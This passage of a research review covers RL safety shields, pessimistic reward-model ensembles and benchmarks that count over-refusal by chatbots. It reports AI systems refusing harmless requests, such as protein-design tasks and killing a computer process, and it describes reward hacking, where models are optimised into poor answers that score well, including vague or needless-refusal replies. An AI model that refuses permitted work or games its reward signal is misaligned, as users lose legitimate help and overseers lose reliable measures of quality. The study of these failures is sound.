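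Coarse models also shrink the set of allowed actions. If the model records distance only in bands of 20 m, a car 39 m from an obstacle falls in the 20–40 m band, so the shield has to treat it as 20 m away. The shield would forbid 20 m/s even if the car could certainly brake at 8 m/s². Narrower bands would help, but they give the program more states to check. Peper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in predicting where a vehicle could go next. A simple box around all its possible positions is easy to draw but includes places the vehicle cannot reach, and a closer-fitting shape removes some of them.

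### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that permits only actions certain to be safe can forbid almost everything. If a robot has a tiny chance of slipping wherever it steps, every route past a pit might be off limits. Designers can allow a small probability of harm instead, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that there may then be no most permissive safe shield.

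Their proof uses a case like this one. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the agent may die at most 50% of the time. An agent that would use the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but an agent that would use it in both always dies. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so it cannot distinguish these agents. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the fatal door in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would use the fatal door only in that room and was therefore already within the limit.

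Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield that allows more choices as the agent acts. It starts with the strictest rules and records the choices it blocks. After each episode (one attempt at the task), it adds a blocked choice to the allowed set if the total risk would stay within the limit even for the worst agent the larger set would allow. The order in which choices are added matters because useless ones added early can use up the permitted risk.

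The table shows their results for agents trained only for reward, with a risk limit of 20%. The strict shield reduced the risk to zero in every task.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the strict shield | Choices allowed by the widening shield | Risk with the widening shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
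| Drone delivery, larger | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 19.7% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the strict shield blocked 98% of its choices. The advantage of widening depends on the limit. With a 5% limit, the widening shield allowed no more of this agent's choices than the strict one did. These figures measure how often the shield allowed the agent's choices, not how much reward the agent earned.

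### When shielding costs reward

In some tasks, shielding does not reduce performance. Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well and often learned faster. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Crashes reduced the agent's score, so the shield mostly blocked actions that a good driver would avoid anyway.

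An unshielded agent can also score well without becoming safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent crossing a grid with lava eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. Shielded agents had few accidents and reached high rewards early.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a safety filter doesn't lower the performance an agent eventually reaches if the filter is permissive enough. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and matched or beat the unfiltered ones. However, the theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, and an unsafe policy may get more reward. It also doesn't cover a filter so strict that it blocks the best safe policy.

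Both kinds of loss appear in an experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). The agent knows which states each action can lead to but not how likely each one is. It counts outcomes to estimate a range for each probability, and the shield uses the worst value in the range. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action. If more data narrowed the range to between 12% and 18%, the shield would allow it.

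In one task, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. The shield tries to keep the chance of a crash over the next 100 steps below 5%. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs:

| Agent | Reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield using the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned shield, updated every 1,500 episodes | 11.02 | 3.5% |
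| Learned shield, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned shield, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The shield with the true probabilities lowered the reward by 10.5 points, which is roughly the effect of the safety requirement itself. The learned shield, updated at the standard interval of 1,000 episodes, lowered it by another 11.6 points but was hardly any safer, so most of this additional loss was due to over-caution. Updating every 1,500 episodes reduced the additional loss to 8.8 points, but no single interval was best in every task.

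The agent in the bottom row was perfectly safe but did little or no better than an agent that visited no checkpoints, which would also score below zero because every step carries a small penalty.

In a second task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a 40.1% chance of an accident. The unshielded agent took the risky road and earned 9.57 points, while the shielded agent took the safe one and earned 5.12. The shield blocked no acceptable option, so the whole loss of 4.45 points came from the safety requirement.

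### Recovering reward as the agent learns

A learned shield may at first block untried actions along with dangerous ones. This can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to relax the shield, as pessimism did with action B in an earlier section.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield 5% of the time and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of their five tasks, including the gravity well. The extra reward therefore required some unprotected experiments during training. (An agent that defers to a mentor would instead leave such experiments to the mentor.)

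With this exploration, the learned shield at its standard setting achieved about 42% of the reward available with the true probabilities in the gravity task. Shortening the shield's lookahead to 50 steps raised the reward to 19.36, almost as much as with the true probabilities, but also raised the chance of an unsafe episode to 13.2%. An agent with better information could have received about the same reward with a third of the risk.

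The pessimistic shield wasn't always the safer choice either. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it. Less familiar routes had wider ranges and so looked more dangerous, and the shield kept the agent on the first route even when a safer one might have existed. A shield that used the best value in each range let the agent explore more.

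### Learned overestimates of danger

Designers often lack the model needed to compute a shield. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. The critic's only safety information is whether the agent has failed.

The training deliberately makes the critic overestimate danger. It raises the critic's estimates for actions the agent currently favours and lowers them for actions already in the agent's records. An action the agent has started to favour but has rarely tried therefore tends to look more dangerous than it is. Before acting, the agent checks its proposed action with the critic. If the estimate is too high, the agent checks up to 100 alternatives, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

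The tests covered five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Its task reward was comparable to or better than that of the other methods, including an ordinary agent with no safety constraint.

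Doing nothing would have been a poor alternative, at least for the walking robot. All the agents in that task started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing still, which avoids most falls, but they were rewarded for walking as fast as possible.

Stricter limits on failure led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted chance of failure to zero, the agent failed quite a few times, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. This is unavoidable if the agent starts with no data, since the critic can learn to recognize failure only from failures. The critic is therefore a conservative but unsound proxy, and its results depend on failures being tolerable during training.

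### Penalties for side effects

Shields and safety critics both need someone to specify what counts as failure. An older line of research tried to avoid this by penalising an agent for having too much effect on its surroundings. In attainable utility preservation, the designer picks one or more extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. With one extra goal, the agent maximises

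reward − λ × |value of the extra goal after the action − its value after doing nothing|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that an action earns 1 but reduces the attainable value of the extra goal from 10 to 7. With λ at 0.1, the action is worth 0.7. With λ at 0.5, it is worth −0.5, so the agent would do better to stand still.

This is stricter than a ban on harmful side effects in that the formula penalises a change in either direction, so it also discourages the agent from gaining a harmless new ability. But it isn't sound, because an action can do harm without affecting the extra goal, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

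In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. It could also destroy green cells without affecting its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed these cells. After the agent had wandered at random, a neural network generated the extra goal, which had nothing to do with green cells.

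The results below compare the penalised agent with an ordinary agent trained by the same algorithm:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, fewer green patterns | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

An agent that avoided disturbing green cells by staying still would get a perfect side-effect score of zero but complete none of these tasks. As Turner and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising λ, the agent became more cautious and then stopped moving altogether.

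They also tried penalising the agent for every difference from the starting position. In two of the tasks where cells didn't appear at random, the agent caused fewer side effects than with attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. This penalty counted changes that would have happened anyway, while the formula above compares each action with doing nothing.

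The penalised agent sometimes earned more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the penalty happened to help it learn, so the reward column may reflect more than the reward lost to caution. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents in the environments where they had trained, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more environments.

### Open environments and the freezing robot

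In the gravity task, researchers could separate the performance lost to over-caution from the performance lost to safety itself because they had written the simulator and knew the true probabilities. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a hospital corridor or a family kitchen, so the owner of a shielded robot could see how much work it did but not how much it would have done with a perfect shield.

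A simulator also provides a complete list of possible states, with the forbidden ones marked, but the designer of a real robot's shield may leave out a dangerous state. SafeLife's designers chose to count disturbing green cells as the side effect, while a household robot could cause harms that nobody had thought to measure. The size of the loss also depends on the designers' choices. There was no over-caution in the two-road task, but it accounted for about half of the lost reward in the gravity task.

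People create a further difficulty because they react to the robot. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd judges every path forward unsafe and stops, or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This can easily happen when the robot avoids every place a person could reach. A pedestrian who might walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds, an area of about 28 square metres. With one person per 10 square metres, almost three people on average could reach any given spot by then, so very few spots are certain to be clear.

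Trautman and Krause found that better predictions of each person's path do little to solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap for the robot, although they would make room if it kept going. The robot stops because its planner treats their movements as unrelated to its own. The interval method made the same kind of error when it treated the two occurrences of x in x − x as unrelated.

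Trautman tested robot navigation planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which expected people to make room. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

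Excessive caution therefore made the robot more dangerous as well as less useful. A simulation that replayed recordings of pedestrians could not have shown this, because people in a recording don't step aside for the robot. But the cooperative planner gives up the guarantee that a worst-case bound was meant to provide, because it relies on predicting that people will make room, and someone looking at a phone might not.

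## Experiments: optimising language models against pessimistic reward estimates

A chatbot's actions are its answers, and nobody can write a rule that recognises a good answer. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains the network to score the preferred answer higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, calls this score a "surrogate" for what the developer wants. The score tends to rise with quality, but a high score does not guarantee a good answer.

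Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers. The training usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers become less like the original model's. Optimisation is light when N is small or the KL penalty is large.

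Light optimisation usually improves the answers, but heavy optimisation tends to find bad answers that score well, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. As with the lucky actions in an earlier section, the problem grows with the number of options, and ranking answers by a low estimate of their quality can reduce it.

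### Three reward models and two answers

One way to get a low estimate is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and take the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Answer Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

X has the higher mean estimate and Y has the higher minimum. Suppose Y's true value is 0.57 and X's is either 0.85, the first two models' estimate, or 0.1, the third's. If X is worth 0.1, choosing by the mean loses 0.47. If X is worth 0.85, choosing by the minimum loses 0.28. X has the higher expected value if the probability that it is worth 0.85 is above about 63%.

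That chance depends on how the system found X. If X and Y were the only candidates, two high scores against one low score would be fairly good evidence for X. If X had the highest mean score of 10,000 answers, the system may well have picked it because two of the models overrate it. Using the minimum score is therefore more likely to be the wrong choice when optimisation is light, and using the mean when it is heavy.

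A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is 0.127 for X and 0.002 for Y, so a multiple of 0.1 still favours X, but any multiple above about 0.27 favours Y.

None of these rules helps if all the models make the same mistake. A long, empty answer that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would beat both X and Y under every rule.

### Ensembles in 2023

The early experiments used language models that were tiny by current standards. Human ratings are expensive, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the small ones and scored the results with the large one. In some tests they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human raters often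 disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

In best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, heavy optimisation eventually lowered the gold score when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. But the percentage gains depend on where the gold scale has its zero. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat those of single models only about 58% of the time, and the three ensemble rules did almost equally well.

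In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Coste and colleagues found no loss from pessimism when optimisation was light, since the pessimistic rules at least matched a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried. The minimum rule has no strength parameter to set. For the variance penalty, they chose a multiple of 0.5 because it gave the best gold score in best-of-N sampling, though many other values also worked well.

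*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less favourable results with reward models trained on real human preferences. The main measure of quality was still a larger reward model. The table shows the scores this larger model gave to a language model trained to summarise posts with the paper's smallest reward models. The ensembles had five members, each pretrained separately.

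| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, mean | Ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (lightest optimisation) | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 (heaviest) | −1.78 | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Pessimism made almost no difference under the lightest optimisation. Under the heaviest, both ensembles did much better than the single model but worse than they had with a larger KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted one standard deviation, so they did not tune the strength of the pessimism.

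Pessimism slightly reduced performance in best-of-N sampling with the largest reward models. When the system chose among 64 summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 90.0% of the time using the mean reward estimate and 88.3% using the minimum. When it chose among 32 replies in a conversation, the figures were 81.6% and 79.2%. With the smallest reward models, the minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

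### Errors that reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that about 50% of answers were lists after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the conversation data. In one summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

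The individual reward models encouraged the same habits, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. When all five scores are inflated, their minimum is inflated too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Models that were pretrained separately shared fewer errors than models that differed only in their later training. Coste and colleagues tested only ensembles of the second kind.

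A reward model used to measure quality can share these errors too. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead used as the judge PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data.

Later researchers reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring outputs performed about as well as three separate reward models. But outputs that share most of a network probably share many of its errors, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work that stresses the need for diverse reward signals. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to reduce the errors with a reward model designed to suppress biases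 such as a preference for length. They report that it substantially reduced reward hacking.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, need only one reward model. Their method, inference-time pessimism, limits how strongly the system can favour an answer that the language model rarely writes, since the reward model is least reliable on those. A setting β controls the caution:

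1. The language model writes N answers and the reward model scores them.
2. A program finds the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over all N answers is 1. This quantity is each answer's weight.
3. The program goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers, 900 are mediocre and worth 0.2, 99 are good and worth 0.7, and one is worthless. The reward model scores the first two groups correctly but gives the worthless answer a 1. With enough answers to choose from, the method picks each type this often:

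| β | Mediocre | Good | Worthless | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 44.7% | 54.4% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 69.3% | 30.7% | 0.49 |
| 0.0003 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The system ends up with mediocre answers if it is too cautious and with the worthless answer if it is not cautious enough. Best-of-40 sampling would also average 0.67 here, but best-of-1,000 would average 0.26, and the average would approach 0 as N grew. With β fixed at 0.01, the average stays near 0.67 however large N becomes.

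The guarantee depends on two quantities. The typical error of the reward model on ordinary answers is ε, the square root of its mean squared error. Coverage, C, measures how far the system must depart from the language model's usual answers to match some better way of answering. If one answer in ten is correct and the better way always picks one of those at random, C is 10. For large enough N, the true quality lost compared with the better way is at most a constant times

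√C × ε + βC + ε²/β.

The second term, the loss from caution, grows with β, while the third, the loss from reward hacking, grows as β shrinks. Setting β to ε/√C, about 0.01 in the example, balances them. The total is then proportional to √C × ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N sampling has a weaker guarantee even with the ideal N. If the reward model became ten times as accurate, the bound would shrink tenfold for inference-time pessimism but less than fivefold for best-of-N.

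Huang and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics and chemistry questions, where true quality meant whether the final answer was correct. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question with each language model and repeatedly drew samples of up to 8,192 answers from these. The results below are for Mistral-7B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. They show the relative change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer.

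| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (the smallest) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (the largest) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but with ArmoRM it left accuracy about 6% lower than best-of-N did. Huang and colleagues say their method may be overly conservative when the reward model already underrates answers. On one problem they examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so optimising harder did no harm.

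These figures all come from heavy optimisation. When N was small, the method often accepted no answer, and the researchers then returned the one with the highest score, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling. The method therefore reduced performance only slightly under light optimisation.

The comparison favours pessimism in one respect, because Huang and colleagues report the best β they tried for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well as their method. They suspect that marking answers only right or wrong hides some of their method's advantage, and that grading whole proofs might show it.

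### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that inference-time pessimism holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so these receive a larger penalty.

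They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, again counting correct answers. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. In each cell, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any N and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
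| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty raised both peak accuracy and accuracy under heavy optimisation, so this test shows no loss from caution. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward score.

Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's share of the final score on GSM8K. As the share rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell to 79.8% when the penalty made up the whole score.

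Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th, and they think the missing line was probably why. Familiarity is also a useful guide in school mathematics because the usual method is normally right. The penalty could reject an original proof, which would look unfamiliar too.

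### Choosing how pessimistic to be

How pessimistic the reward estimate should be depends on how wrong the reward model is, which a developer usually doesn't know. Coste et al., Huang et al. and Yu et al. all looked for good settings using their measure of true quality. A developer whose chatbot gives medical or personal advice has no such measure, and a larger reward model used in its place may share the smaller one's errors.

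Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing how heavily to optimise, which in best-of-N sampling means choosing N. Under the conditions they assume, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets heavier. HedgeTune searches for that point using a limited sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. But a sample large enough to estimate average quality may contain no examples of a rare, serious harm, so the setting with the best average quality could still be too permissive.

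Pessimism may also encourage needless refusals. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists "overly cautious responses" among its examples of reward hacking, including replies that begin with an apology and a refusal. If every reward model in an ensemble scores refusals too highly, taking the minimum won't correct the error. It could even make refusals more common, because a stock refusal may, like answer Y, get similar middling scores from all the models, while the scores for a detailed, helpful reply vary more.

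## Experiments: test sets that count wrongly refused requests

Researchers can find out whether a chatbot refuses too often by asking it questions that people have already judged harmless. A good test set also contains dangerous requests that look similar, because otherwise a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 80 of 100 dangerous requests, but the first also refuses 80 of 100 harmless ones while the second refuses only 5. They would get the same score on a test with only dangerous requests. Including the harmless requests shows that only the second can usually tell the two kinds apart.

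### Harmless questions that look dangerous

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first test set dedicated to over-refusal. XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts and 200 dangerous ones for comparison. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2 declined because it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". A matching dangerous prompt would ask how to kill a person.

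*OR-Bench* (2024) applied the idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 harmless prompts made by rewriting toxic ones. It also has a harder subset of 1,000 and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites OR-Bench's main result, a rank correlation of 0.878 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety score and by over-refusal rate gave the same order.

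### Whether models that refuse more are safer

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them small, and found almost no such relationship. These are some of their results on OR-Bench's prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
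| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, and they conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially doesn't predict how it handles toxic prompts. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, their published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so the other models did tend to give fewer harmful answers if they refused more. With so few models, even that could be chance. The individual cases are more convincing. Qwen shows that a model can do well on both measures, and Airavata shows that a model can refuse a great deal and still give many harmful answers.

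OR-Bench's safety score is the share of toxic prompts that a model refuses, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted answers that a judge considered harmful. A model that answers a toxic prompt by correcting its premise would lose points on the first measure but not the second.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no clear relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.10 across 72 models. On average, these models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robot carer.

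An overall refusal rate can hide higher rates for prompts that mention particular groups. On another test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### The same task at three levels of risk

Harmless and toxic prompts often differ in topic and style as well as danger, and a model might react to any of these. Weidener and colleagues tried to isolate danger by writing 47 protein-design tasks and giving each one three different targets, which makes 141 prompts. In one task, the user wants a protein that will bind tightly to:

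- a common human protein, in the harmless version
- a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, in the borderline version
- a bacterial toxin that US rules control, in the "dual-use" version, meaning that the work could help or harm people

In May 2026 they gave each prompt five times to 19 models, and other language models classified the answers. The share of prompts refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well each model distinguished the versions, they used Youden's J:

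J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing or refuses at random. A negative score means the model refuses harmless prompts more often than dangerous ones. Here the dual-use prompts count as dangerous. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of them and 91.5% of the harmless prompts, so it scores 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

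| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

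Refusing another harmless prompt raises a model's overall refusal rate but lowers its J. Ranking the models by refusal rate makes Kimi look safest, even though it barely distinguishes a human protein from a controlled toxin. Grok has the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

J gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it isn't a complete measure of quality either. Grok answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and Opus 4.5 answered none. With equal numbers of harmless and dual-use requests, Opus 4.5 would do less total damage than Grok if answering a dual-use request were more than 1.6 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If harmless requests were 1,000 times as common, that threshold would rise to about 1,600 times.

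Developers can avoid this problem by publishing both rates. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures give a J of 0.70, but the prompts differ from those used to test Grok, so the figures don't show how the two models compare.

### More refusals from Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically on these prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them harmless and two borderline. No prompt changed in the other direction. The share of harmless prompts refused rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

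Weidener and colleagues call this worse calibration rather than improved safety. The harm to legitimate users is clear, but the test could not have detected an improvement on dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. The test also included no disguised requests or deliberate attempts to trick the model, which the stricter behaviour might have stopped.

Almost all of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, which suggests that a standard filter produced them. The results therefore describe the service users get, including any filter around the model. Refusals also depended on the type of task. Even for ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a structure.

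### Hazards that the wording doesn't reveal

In RefusalBench's prompts, the name of the target reveals the risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it doesn't. Biologists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One task with a concealed hazard is an ordinary-sounding request to produce "the protein in the FASTA file" (FASTA is a standard format for sequences). The protein is a toxin, but an agent has to analyse the sequence to find out.

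Wintermute and colleagues ran ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, which would make J negative.

The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations, so the combinations that caught more concealed hazards mostly refused more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the requests, since most refusals came from filters that ran before the model had examined any data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

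A filter that reacts to wording can therefore be both over-cautious and unsound. Suppose it scores how dangerous a request sounds from 0 to 10, and gives 8 to the antivenom task and 2 to the request to produce the hidden toxin. A cut-off of 5 blocks only the antivenom research, and any cut-off low enough to block the toxin blocks both. Making this filter stricter won't help much until it can detect what is in the file.

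The size of the difference partly reflects how the biologists wrote the tasks. The routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", while the concealed hazards avoid obvious warning signs. The results show that these filters can block routine work and allow concealed hazards, but not that they block more legitimate research than misuse in practice.

Asking agents to judge whether a task was acceptable helped a little. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards when asked this, up from 13% when simply assigned the task. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20%. Few runs got past the filters, so these figures are preliminary.

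Models sometimes detect a harmful purpose even when a request is worded to hide it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The task was worded to conceal its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time.

### Three sets of biology questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divided 542 questions by how much access people should have to the answers:

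- 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these for almost everyone.
- 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

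They tested 52 models as ordinary users would encounter them, so a refusal was correct for the first two sets. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of those questions. They differed much less on harmless questions, and most answered over 98% of them. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the dangerous and restricted questions than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

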